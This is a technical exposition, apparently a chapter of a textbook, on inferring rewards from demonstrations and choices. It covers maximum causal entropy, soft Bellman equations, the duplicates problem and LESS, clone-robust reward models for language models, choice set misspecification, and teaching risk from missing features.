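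Loops in real road networks also complicate spreading probability over routes, because they make the number of possible routes infinite. Suppose that at some point a driver could circle any of three blocks, any number of times, and that each circuit has a reward of $-c$. There are $3^k$ ways to make $k$ circuits, and together they contribute $(3e^{-c})^k$ to the sum that normalizes the probabilities. The sum is finite only if $c$ is greater than ln 3, or about 1.099. Otherwise the formula gives no probabilities, even when every circuit lowers the total reward. The Google Maps researchers ran into this problem when rewards came close to zero during training, and managed it with careful starting values and stopping rules. The turn-based model doesn't have this problem, because it considers only the best continuation.

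### A sure payment or a gamble

Every turn on the Pittsburgh map led to a known road, but the formula for routes can be badly misleading when actions have random results. Suppose money is the only feature, and a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both options have the same expected payment, and the demonstrator is indifferent, taking each half the time.

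For random results, Ziebart and colleagues proposed multiplying the exponential of each path's reward by the probabilities of the chance events along it. There are three paths here. The sure payment gets $e^w$, winning the gamble gets $\tfrac12e^{2w}$, and losing it gets $\tfrac12$. Dividing all three by $e^w$ and adding the two gambling paths gives

$$P(\text{gamble})=\frac{\tfrac12(e^w+e^{-w})}{1+\tfrac12(e^w+e^{-w})}=\frac{\cosh w}{1+\cosh w}.$$

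Since $\cosh w$ is 1 when $w=0$ and greater than 1 otherwise, the formula gives a probability of one half only if the weight is zero. The learner therefore infers that the demonstrator does not care about money.

That conclusion is unwarranted. If a demonstrator chooses by expected reward, both options are worth $w$, and the Boltzmann model predicts an even split for every weight, so the choices contain no information about how much the demonstrator values money. The route-based formula still gives a definite answer because it treats winning as a choice, and so predicts that a demonstrator with a positive weight will favour the winning path.

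Gleave and Toyer give a more drastic example. An agent can take a sure path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5. Without discounting, the formula still gives the shortcut a probability of one third, because it accounts for the risk of failure by subtracting a fixed ln 2 from the reward of the successful path. With heavy discounting, the shortcut even becomes the more likely choice, because it reaches the goal sooner.

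The same flaw can lead the learner to infer a preference from luck. Suppose the demonstrator makes twenty choices, gambles on ten of them and wins seven times. The demonstrator takes each option equally often, as before, and only the results are better, with an average payment of 1.2. If the learner fits the formula to the complete paths by maximum likelihood, it finds $e^w=1.5$, which gives a weight of 0.405. In the fitted distribution, gambles pay off 69% of the time.

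Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula as an approximation that assumes chance has a limited effect on behaviour. Their exact version treats all the random results as drawn in advance, spreads probability over the paths that fit each draw, and averages over the draws. Under this version, the demonstrator takes the gamble with probability one half at every weight, but at a large weight takes it nearly always if it will win and almost never if it will lose. The average payment approaches 1.5 as the weight grows, which nobody could achieve without knowing the results beforehand. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia say that letting choices depend on future states produces an "overly optimistic agent".

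### Maximum causal entropy

The solution is to count only the uncertainty in the demonstrator's choices, given what the demonstrator could have known at the time. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed maximizing

$$H(A\,\|\,S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E\big[-\log P(a_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_t,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. This is the causal entropy. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed the idea into a doctoral thesis, with applications to taxi routes, people walking indoors and games. Researchers still use it. For example, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, apply it to very large populations whose members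 respond to the behaviour of the population as a whole.

The entropy of complete paths is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the chance events. A learner that maximized this total while keeping the odds of the gamble fixed would predict gambling two thirds of the time, whatever the weight on money. Having two possible results would raise the gamble's predicted probability, just as having two routes behind it raised the probability of the shared turn. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the entropy of the chance events "bonus entropy" and notes that causal entropy removes it.

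Relative entropy shows how the 2008 formula differs. Ziebart and colleagues' review uses a baseline in which the probability of a path is proportional to the probabilities of its chance events. If the fitted distribution is free to change the odds of those events, minimizing relative entropy to this baseline gives the 2008 formula. If it has to keep the known odds, the chance terms cancel, and minimizing relative entropy is the same as maximizing causal entropy. The three approaches give the following probabilities of gambling:

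| Weight on money | Entropy of complete paths, odds fixed | 2008 formula | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.607 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.790 | 0.500 |

To find the policy that maximizes causal entropy, the learner works backwards from the last step. Assume that features and transitions depend only on the current state and action. As before, a weight enforces each feature's constraint, so the policy must maximize the expected total of $w\cdot f(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)$. At the last step, this means choosing the action probabilities in each state $s$ to maximize

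$$\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\big(w\cdot f(s,a)-\log\pi_T(a\mid s)\big).$$

The solution $\pi_T(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(w\cdot f(s,a))$. Substituting it back gives a maximum of $\log\sum_a\exp(w\cdot f(s,a))$, which is the value $V_T(s)$ of reaching state $s$ at the last step.

One step earlier, an action brings its immediate reward plus the average value of the state that follows. The problem has the same form, with this sum in place of the immediate reward. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives

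$$Q_t(s,a)=w\cdot f(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)},$$

where $V_{T+1}$ is zero. These are the soft Bellman equations. Replacing the logarithm of the summed exponentials with an ordinary maximum gives the Bellman equation, the standard way to compute an optimal policy. The weights come from the same kind of gradient as in MaxEnt IRL.

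The soft Bellman equations average the value of the next state over the possible outcomes. The 2008 formula instead uses $\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)e^{V_{t+1}(s')}$, which is at least as large as that average and gives more influence to good outcomes. The soft Bellman equations value the gamble at $w$, the same as the sure payment, while the 2008 formula values it at $w+\log\cosh w$. The difference is 0.434 at $w=1$ and 1.325 at $w=2$. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues described their earlier approach as one in which the agent accepts a penalty to ignore the true randomness.

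When each action has only one possible result, the two terms are equal, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two models are then identical. On the three roads to work, the value of reaching the second junction is ln 2, so the turn shared by two routes is twice as probable as the turn onto the third, and each route again has a probability of one third. The policy chooses one turn at a time but values each turn by all the routes that follow it, whereas the turn-based model counts only the best of those routes.

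Using causal entropy also changes the result for the lucky gambler. Every policy has an expected payment of exactly 1, so none can match an observed average of 1.2. To keep the constraint achievable, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey calculate the observed averages from the demonstrator's choices and the known odds, which gives 1 here. Every policy then meets the constraint. The one with the most causal entropy gambles half the time, and any weight on money produces it.

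The 2010 paper compared the two approaches in a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own probability of succeeding when it tried to move and its own preference for or against sharing a square with the others. The learner saw five sequences of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. Causal entropy consistently gave better predictions than the route-based approach across six versions of the game, which is fair evidence that the correction matters when moves often fail. It is weaker evidence about people, because the demonstrators were computer programs that followed optimal policies with varying planning horizons.

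### The features that the guarantee covers

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also extended Grünwald and Dawid's betting argument to sequential decisions. A predictor who knows the odds of all chance events and the demonstrator's feature expectations has to predict each action from what has happened so far, with the same logarithmic loss. Predicting with the maximum causal entropy policy minimizes the greatest expected loss that any behaviour with those feature expectations could cause.

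The soft Bellman equations make the proof short. The loss at each step is $V_t(s_t)-Q_t(s_t,a_t)$, and $Q_t$ contains the average of the next value. When the expected losses are added up, the intermediate values cancel. If $F$ is the vector of required feature expectations, what remains is

$$E[V_1(s_1)]-w\cdot F.$$

This number is the same for every demonstrator with those feature expectations, and it equals the causal entropy of the predicted policy. The rest of the proof is the same as for a single bet.

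The guarantee limits the prediction loss even when the demonstrator cares about something that the modeller didn't list. But it ensures that the model matches the demonstrator's averages only for the listed features, and so matches the demonstrator's performance only for rewards that are weighted sums of those features. In the gamble, a demonstrator who always takes the sure payment has the same expected payment as one who always gambles, so the maximum causal entropy method predicts an even split for both. Its loss is ln 2 per choice, the same as guessing at random, and no method that uses only the average payment can guarantee a smaller loss.

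If the cautious demonstrator dislikes variation, a policy that gambles half the time matches the average payment exactly but does worse by the demonstrator's own standards. The modeller could add the square of the payment as a second feature. Its expected value is 1 for the sure payment and 2 for the gamble. A demonstrator who gambles 20% of the time then gets a weight of −ln 4, or about −1.386, on the squared payment. The weight on the payment itself remains undetermined because both options have the same expected payment. To learn that weight, the modeller would have to offer a choice between options with different expected payments.

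### Judy Benjamin with a random region

In one version of the Judy Benjamin problem, maximizing causal entropy gives the popular answer, which keeps the probability of Blue at 1/2. In this version, chance puts the patrol in Blue or Red territory at even odds, and the patrol then chooses one of the two areas in its region. As in the original, the constraint is that a patrol in Red chooses the headquarters area with probability 3/4. The causal entropy is half the entropy of the choice within Blue plus half the entropy of the choice within Red. No policy can change the odds of the region, so Blue stays at 1/2, the Red headquarters area gets 3/8, and the other Red area gets 1/8.

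The 2008 formula would give Blue 0.533 even here, because its weights can change the odds of chance events. Causal entropy also gives 0.533 if the patrol chooses its own region, since all the uncertainty then lies in its choices. Van Fraassen's original puzzle leaves out how the patrol got where it is, so the answer of 1/2 depends on an assumption the modeller has added.

Anyone modelling taxi drivers has to make the same distinction. Passengers usually decide where a cab goes, so the Pittsburgh study took each destination as given. Its weights therefore reflect only preferences among routes between the same two places. If the model had treated destinations as the drivers' choices, frequent trips to the airport could have looked like a preference for airport roads.

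## Similar routes and the counting of alternatives

Even when the destination is known, as it was for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the modeller has to decide which routes to list and which to count as the same. For the driver who takes the river road on 80% of trips, listing two inland variants instead of one raised the river weight from 1.386 to 2.079. With ten variants it would be ln 40, or 3.689. A model that learned the weight of 1.386 from the shorter list would predict, on a map with two inland variants, that the driver takes the river road on only two thirds of trips.

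### The duplicates problem

Psychologists and economists knew of this difficulty long before anyone inferred rewards from behaviour. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule in which every option $o$ has a positive desirability $v(o)$ and people choose it with probability

$$P(o)=\frac{v(o)}{\sum_{o'}v(o')}.$$

If $v(o)=e^{R(o)}$, Luce's rule is the Boltzmann model. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. A year later, the economist Gérard Debreu objected that duplicates of an option unduly influence the probabilities.

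Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, use guesses at a stranger's favourite pet to illustrate the problem. If "dog" and "cat" are the only options and have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half. Adding "feline", a synonym for "cat" with the same reward, lowers the probability of "dog" to one third, although people's preferences between the animals have not changed.

Exact duplicates are easy to merge, but near-duplicates are harder. A robot arm's possible motions form a continuum, so every motion has countless near-duplicates.

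### One path on the left, three on the right

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether similar options affect people's choices as much as the Boltzmann model predicts. They recruited 80 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to choose a short path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. To account for any existing preference for one side, a control group chose between mirror-image left and right paths. A second group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns. Both groups could also choose a bad path through the obstacle, included as an attention check. Three people failed the check, leaving 40 in the control group and 37 in the other.

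In the control group, 47.5% went left. If the second group had the same preferences and considered the three right-hand paths equally good, the Boltzmann model predicts that

$$\frac{0.475}{0.475+3\times 0.525}=23\%$$

would go left. Bobu and colleagues' own model, LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), treats the three right-hand paths as a single option and predicts 47.5% again. In fact 41% went left. This differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (chi-square 6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (chi-square 0.72, p = 0.4).

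These tests treat the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction to about 0.08, so the tests overstate the evidence against that prediction. Both models gave the three right-hand paths equal probability, but people favoured the one that ran furthest along the right edge.

### Dividing by the crowd

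LESS adapts a rule by the economist Faruk Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as a green car, and then one of the options that have it. Bobu and colleagues use a path's whole list of features as its attribute, so paths with identical features share the probability of one option. They then soften this so that nearly identical paths share most of it. Over a finite list of paths, the formula is

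$$P(\xi)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{D(\xi)},\qquad D(\xi)=\sum_{\xi'}\exp\Big(-\frac{\|\phi(\xi)-\phi(\xi')\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ contains the path's features. Each term of $D(\xi)$ measures the similarity of two paths, from 1 if their features are identical down to nearly 0 if they are far apart. The sum includes the path itself, so $D(\xi)$ is roughly the number of listed paths that resemble $\xi$. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how far apart two paths can be and still count as similar. Bobu and colleagues choose the value that best describes how a sample of paths is spread over feature space.

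This is the exponential formula with a baseline proportional to $1/D(\xi)$. For the driver with two inland variants, let $s$ be the similarity between the variants, and suppose that neither resembles the river road. Each variant then has $D=1+s$, and the river weight is

$$w=\ln\frac{8}{1+s}.$$

The value is 2.079 if the variants have nothing in common, 1.674 if their similarity is one half, and 1.386 if they are identical. When only identical paths count as similar, the formula is equivalent to Grünwald's repair, which starts from equal probabilities for the possible feature values.

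The modeller still has to decide what makes two routes similar. Transport researchers usually judge this by shared roads. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews several corrections for overlapping routes, including "path-size" terms, which lower a route's score according to how much road it shares with others. Two parallel inland streets with the same features share no road, so a path-size correction counts them as two routes. LESS counts them as one, and we can't tell from the driver's 80% which count is right.

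### Crowded and sparse regions

The number of similar options also affects how much a learner concludes from a single demonstration. In the grid with one path on the left and three on the right, suppose the learner compares the hypothesis that the demonstrator is indifferent between the sides with the hypothesis that the demonstrator values the demonstrated side 2 units of reward more than the other. Under the Boltzmann model, a trip along the left path is 2.84 times as probable if the demonstrator prefers the left as it is if the demonstrator is indifferent, but a trip along one particular right-hand path is only 1.28 times as probable if the demonstrator prefers the right. Under LESS, both ratios are 1.76.

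The Boltzmann learner infers little from the right-hand trip because any reward that makes this path attractive also makes its two neighbours attractive, and much of the probability goes to them. A demonstration in a sparse region has few similar alternatives, so a reward that favours it can make it very probable. If people treat similar paths as one option, a Boltzmann learner therefore learns too little from demonstrations in crowded regions and too much from those in sparse ones.

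Bobu and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators that preferred to stay close to or away from two objects on a grid. They used eight rewards, generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, and had a learner based on each model infer the reward from every set. On average, each learner gave the true reward a higher probability when its own model had generated the data. The choice of model therefore matters, but the simulations can't show which model describes people.

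In one simulated case, the Boltzmann learner was right even though the demonstrations came from LESS. Two demonstrations in a fairly crowded region passed close to the lower object, which suggested that the demonstrator didn't mind it. The rest were in a sparse region and kept away from both objects, which suggested that the demonstrator disliked both. The LESS learner split its probability between the two explanations. The Boltzmann learner gave the first two demonstrations almost no weight and became confident that the demonstrator disliked both objects. It would have been just as confident in the wrong answer if the two misleading demonstrations had been in the sparse region.

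Bobu and colleagues also simulated demonstrators who judged similarity partly by a path's average position on the grid, a feature that didn't affect their reward and was hidden from the learner. LESS still inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model. The researchers took this result "with a grain of salt", because if a hidden feature made every path distinct to the demonstrator, the demonstrator's choices would be close to the Boltzmann model's.

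### Twelve people and a coffee mug

For a robot arm, the learner cannot add up all possible motions, so it compares each demonstration with a sample of them. A different sample can lead to a different inferred reward. To measure this effect, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a seven-jointed arm as it carried a coffee mug. The three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from the person's own body. For each demonstration, the researchers repeated the inference with ten different samples at each of five sample sizes (10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 motions) and measured how much the results disagreed at each size.

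In the laptop task with samples of up to 100 motions, LESS gave significantly more consistent results than the Boltzmann model. With 300 or more, the difference was not significant. The table task showed a similar trend. In the task about the person's own body, the methods differed significantly only at 1,000 motions, perhaps because those demonstrations were more ambiguous.

When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations for each task, the result reversed and the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They attribute this to the model learning most from sparse regions. At least one of 12 demonstrations is likely to lie in a sparse region, and it then dominates the inference whichever motions are in the sample. The researchers could not measure accuracy because they did not know the 12 people's true rewards. The pooled result may therefore show either that LESS works less well with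 varied demonstrations or that the Boltzmann model consistently infers the same wrong rewards.

Both models treat individual motions or trips as the alternatives. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead assign probabilities to whole policies. In their example, someone walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. With trips as the alternatives and a known reward, the four walks don't change the Boltzmann model's prediction that the person will take the shorter route on the fifth day. The model predicts the longer route if the alternatives are policies, because the walks are then evidence of a habit.

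### Similar answers in language model training

Developers of language models often learn a reward from people's choices between answers to the same question, and a model can produce many versions of one answer. Xu and colleagues show that offering several versions of one answer can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose that 60% of people prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones, and that people choose at random among answers of the kind they like. If they are offered one of each, the inferred reward is higher for the detailed answer by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If they are offered two detailed answers and one short one, they choose each detailed answer 30% of the time and the short one 40%, so the inferred reward is higher for the short answer by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288.

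Xu and colleagues found the same reversal in a trained reward model. They used a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4, standing in for human annotators, preferred its own more informative answers to GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of one answer from each model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, but one trained on sets of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer did worse than chance.

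Showing people only two answers at a time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If one reward explained everyone's choices, enough comparisons would recover it despite any duplicates. When people disagree, there may be no such reward, and the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others in the data. Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Romance beats art in 60% of comparisons, art beats food in 70%, and romance beats food in 55%. Romance wins 57.5% on average and art 55%, so romance ranks first. If the data include a second, nearly identical answer about food, romance wins 56.7% and art 60%. Art now ranks first, although no one's opinion of art or romance has changed.

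Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard method is not robust to near-duplicates, even with unlimited data. Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Comparisons between answers with small weights then count for less. In one illustration, an answer has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy joins the data, the two have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, a total of 0.42, so the other answers lose little influence.

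Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to write the descriptions and simulate three types of annotator. When they added near-duplicates, the topic with the highest reward under the standard method changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same. They note that this doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

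The weights depend on a measure of distance, as LESS does. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the guarantee holds only when the numerical representation of the answers, the distance and the space of possible answers are all fixed. The designer has to specify when two answers count as close instead of finding duplicates.

This can be difficult even for short texts, as Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) found in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*. They studied small language models that choose one option from a list, for example to identify the purpose of a customer's message, and corrected each option's score for its effective number of copies, much as LESS does. In one model's internal representation, unrelated options had an average similarity of 0.80, on a scale where identical options score 1, so the correction would have treated most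 of them as duplicates. Subtracting the average representation of many options lowered the similarity of unrelated options to 0.46 and left that of paraphrases at 0.93.

Even then, the correction helped only some models. Five paraphrases of a wrong option reduced one model's accuracy from 96% to 57%, and the correction raised it to 74%. Another model's accuracy fell from 88% to 56%, and the correction made no difference. That model processes all the options together, so the paraphrases distorted its scores before the correction was applied.

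*DeepHalo* (2026) instead presents a neural choice model in which an option's utility can depend on which other options are present, so adding a similar option can lower it. Estimating such effects requires choices from more than one set of options, like those of the two groups on Mechanical Turk, so a record of one driver choosing among the same roads every day isn't enough.

### Options the demonstrator did not have

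A learner can also infer the wrong reward by assuming that the demonstrator had options that weren't available, or by leaving out options that were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

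They simulated such errors on four grids with a goal and patches of lava. The simulated demonstrator took the best path on its own list, while the learner applied the Boltzmann model to a different list. Regret is the true reward lost by comparison with a learner that has the correct list, so a negative value means that the error helped. Each row of the table averages 24 cases:

| Paths the learner considers | Best path on either list | Mean regret |
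|---|---|---|
| Only some of the demonstrator's | Available to both | 0.040 |
| All of the demonstrator's, plus others | Available to both | −0.040 |
| Some of the demonstrator's, plus others | Available to both | −0.001 |
| All of the demonstrator's, plus others | Only on the learner's list | 0.228 |
| Some of the demonstrator's, plus others | Only on the learner's list | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the learner did. A few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7, account for the average in the last row.

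The first two rows are exact opposites because, if the demonstrator would choose the same path from either list, swapping the lists swaps the correct learner with the mistaken one and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is therefore zero whenever each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped. This result concerns only the average, so a particular wrong list can still do harm.

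The worst errors occur when the demonstrator's choice is the worst option on the learner's list. Suppose a driver can take a road with two tolls or a road with three, and takes the one with two. The learner's list includes that road, a road with one toll and a toll-free road, but not the road with three tolls. Because the driver's choice has the most tolls on the list, the learner infers that the driver likes tolls, and a larger weight on tolls always fits the choice better, so no finite weight fits best. If the road with three tolls is added to the list, the best-fitting weight falls to 0.42 per toll, which still has the wrong sign.

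Freedman and colleagues suggest listing too many options rather than too few, because a learner that considers all the demonstrator's options avoids most of the worst cases. Yet in both of their realistic examples, the list is too long. The robot in the shop listed a pack that the shopper hadn't noticed. In the other example, the demonstrator considers only paths that end at the goal, while the learner also considers one that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal, and it infers a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666. A longer list also contains more near-duplicates, so the learner needs a rule for counting them.

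Tran and colleagues describe the same problem in transport research, where analysts don't observe which routes a traveller considered. Generating a list of plausible routes can bias the estimates unless the analyst corrects for how the list was made. Research on reward learning still often takes the set of alternatives as given. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, models demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback as Boltzmann choices from specified sets.

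A correct list of options isn't enough if people overlook differences between them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, multiplies each reward difference by the attention people pay to it, so a large difference that is hard to notice looks like a small one. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but people notice the difference between B and C far more than the other two differences. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the standard method ranks B above A, but it would rank A first without the comparisons between B and C.

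When attention varies like this, the fitted reward depends on which pairs people compare, and generally no single reward fits all the comparisons. Xing found such inconsistencies, too large to be sampling noise, in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare language models' answers. Uneven attention could explain them, but so could disagreement among voters, even if each voter is consistent.

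## A learner that lacks a feature the demonstrator cares about

A learner that knows every option the demonstrator had can still infer the wrong preference if it describes those options by the wrong features. If the river road is also the only road without a toll, a modeller who lists only "riverside" as a feature will attribute the driver's feelings about tolls to the river. Real features rarely overlap this completely, but a partial overlap leads to the same kind of mistake, even when the learner perfectly matches the demonstrator's averages on the listed features.

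### A proxy that fits the average

A driver chooses among three roads. Let $x$ be 1 for a riverside road and $y$ be 1 for a toll-free one. Road A has features $(x,y) = (1,1)$, road B has $(0,0)$ and road C has $(1,0)$. The driver follows the Boltzmann model and cares only about tolls, with a weight of 2 on $y$. The roads have relative probabilities of $e^2$, 1 and 1, so the driver takes A on 78.7% of trips and B and C on 10.65% each.

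The modeller lists only $x$. Its observed average is 0.8935, the combined share of A and C. Because A and C look the same to the model, it gives them equal probability, and the weight has to satisfy

$$\frac{2e^w}{2e^w+1}=0.8935.$$

This gives $e^w=4.19$ and a weight of 1.43. The learner concludes that the driver likes rivers.

Suppose the driver must then choose between a riverside toll road, (1,0), and an inland road without a toll, (0,1). The learner predicts that the driver will take the riverside road with probability 0.81, but the true probability is 0.12.

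The modeller could not have detected the missing feature from the average of $x$, because the model reproduces that average exactly and would still do so with more trips. The model's average log-likelihood is −0.958 and a model that included $y$ would reach −0.666, but the modeller would have to think of $y$ to make that comparison.

The split between A and C reveals the error. The model predicts that the driver takes them equally often, but the driver actually takes A more than seven times as often as C. Even ten trips, with A taken eight times and B and C once each, might be enough to raise suspicion, because an even split would send at least eight of nine riverside trips along A only about 2% of the time. However, the test shows only that A has some advantage over C, and the reason could be a toll, a better surface or a bakery. Merging options with identical listed features, as LESS does,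 removes even this evidence and raises the weight on $x$ to 2.13.

The size of the error depends on which roads happen to exist. Let D be an inland road without a toll, (0,1). The driver's preferences are the same in every row below:

| Roads available | Average of $x$ | Inferred weight on $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.881 | 2.00 |
| A, B and C | 0.893 | 1.43 |
| A, B and D | 0.468 | 0.57 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.500 | 0 |

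If the only roads are A and B, the two features coincide, and the mistake could not be detected from any record of trips. With all four roads, the features vary independently, so leaving out $y$ does not distort the weight on $x$. An experimenter can arrange this balance for features on the list, but can hardly do so for one nobody has thought of.

### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much a learner could lose by matching the wrong features. They assume that the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, with $w^*$ scaled to length 1, and that the learner observes only $M\phi(s)$, where the matrix $M$ represents its view of the world. In the simplest case, $M$ picks out some of the features and drops the rest. The teaching risk is

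$$\rho(M;w^*)=\max_{Mv=0,\ \|v\|\le 1} w^*\cdot v.$$

Here $v$ is a change in the features that is invisible to the learner. The risk is the most the true reward can change per unit of invisible change, and it equals the length of the part of $w^*$ in the invisible directions. It is 0 if the learner sees everything that matters and 1 if it sees nothing that matters. The learner that knows about rivers but not tolls has a risk of 1.

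A bound on performance follows directly. If the learner's policy $\pi_L$ matches the demonstrator's policy $\pi_D$ in every feature the learner sees, the difference between their feature expectations is invisible to the learner, so

$$\big|w^*\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_D)-\mu(\pi_L)\big)\big|\le\rho\,\big\|\mu(\pi_D)-\mu(\pi_L)\big\|.$$

On the three roads, a learner that samples from its own model avoids tolls on 44.7% of trips instead of 78.7%. This loss of 0.34 equals the bound. If the match is approximate, with an error below $\epsilon$ in the learner's features, the loss is less than $\epsilon/\sigma+\rho D$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which $M$ scales a direction that the learner can see. When the learner has all the true features, $\rho$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 1, so the bound reduces to Abbeel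 and Ng's guarantee.

Haug and colleagues' second result is that an optimal demonstrator looks suboptimal to a learner with a positive teaching risk. Suppose the feature expectations that policies can reach fill a disc of radius 1, the true weights are (0.8, 0.6), and the learner sees only the first feature, which makes the risk 0.6. The best point on the disc is (0.8, 0.6), with a true reward of 1. The learner sees a demonstrator who collects 0.8 of a feature when 1 was possible. Only a weight of zero on that feature would make 0.8 optimal. If the learner copies the 0.8, it could end up at (0.8, −0.6), where the true reward is only 0.28. Haug and colleagues also bound the apparent shortfall by $D\,\|M\|\,\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\|M\|$ is the largest factor by which $M$ stretches any vector. Here the bound is 1.5, and the shortfall itself is 0.2.

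A demonstrator does not always look suboptimal to a learner that lacks a feature. The proof that it does assumes that the set of reachable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In the three-road example, this set is a triangle, and a driver who always takes A is at one of its corners. That driver is optimal for the true reward and also looks optimal to a learner who thinks the driver likes rivers. Any task with finitely many states and actions has such corners.

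Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells, whose rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each cell has its own feature, and the agent starts in a random cell and moves left or right at every step. The learner sees only the feature of the central cell. Since that cell has zero reward, the learner sees no part of $w^*$ and the teaching risk is 1. An optimal demonstrator heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step on the unnormalized scale. The mirror-image policy heads left and averages −0.75, but visits the central cell equally often. A learner that only matches feature expectations could adopt either policy. A maximum-entropy learner would favour neither side, so its expected reward would be zero.

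In this situation, a demonstration that earns less reward can be more useful to the learner. If the demonstrator instead alternates between the central cell and the one to its right, the average reward falls to 0.25. But the only other deterministic policy that matches it on the learner's features is the mirror image, which averages −0.25, so the learner's worst-case reward rises by 0.5 per step.

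Haug and colleagues ran experiments on a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features, one for each two-by-two block. They gave learners random views of these features, with between 1 and 100 dimensions, and had them match an optimal demonstrator. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well despite a fairly high risk, especially when later rewards counted almost as much as early ones, so the bound is usually too pessimistic.

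In another experiment, the teacher added features to the learner's view, one per round, from a random set of 70. Choosing the feature that most reduced the teaching risk worked much better than choosing at random. It did slightly worse than simulating the whole learning process for every candidate feature, but simulation took far longer and required knowledge of the learner's algorithm. On a smaller grid with two valuable blocks and two obstacles, a teacher using the risk-based method usually taught one of those four features first. Calculating the teaching risk requires $w^*$, so the method can help a teacher who knows the true reward, but a learner cannot calculate its own risk.

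### A robot's confidence in its own features

A robot that learns from people needs some sign in their behaviour that its feature list is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, looked for such a sign in physical corrections, where a person pushes a robot arm while it moves. The standard method changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much the push changed that feature. Suppose the robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. If someone pushes the arm away from their body and happens to lower it too, the robot learns to stay closer to the table.

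Their remedy starts by splitting the weights into a direction and a size. With rewards in place of the costs they use, the probability of a path $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)\big),$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ contains the path's feature totals, $\theta$ has length 1 and $\beta$ is at least 0. The product $\beta\theta$ is the usual weight vector. The robot infers $\theta$ and $\beta$ together. If some direction explains the behaviour well, a large $\beta$ fits best. If none does, the best fit is a $\beta$ near zero, where all paths are about equally likely and the data no longer favour any direction. The robot's beliefs about $\theta$ then stay close to what they were before. In later work the researchers call $\beta$ the situational confidence.

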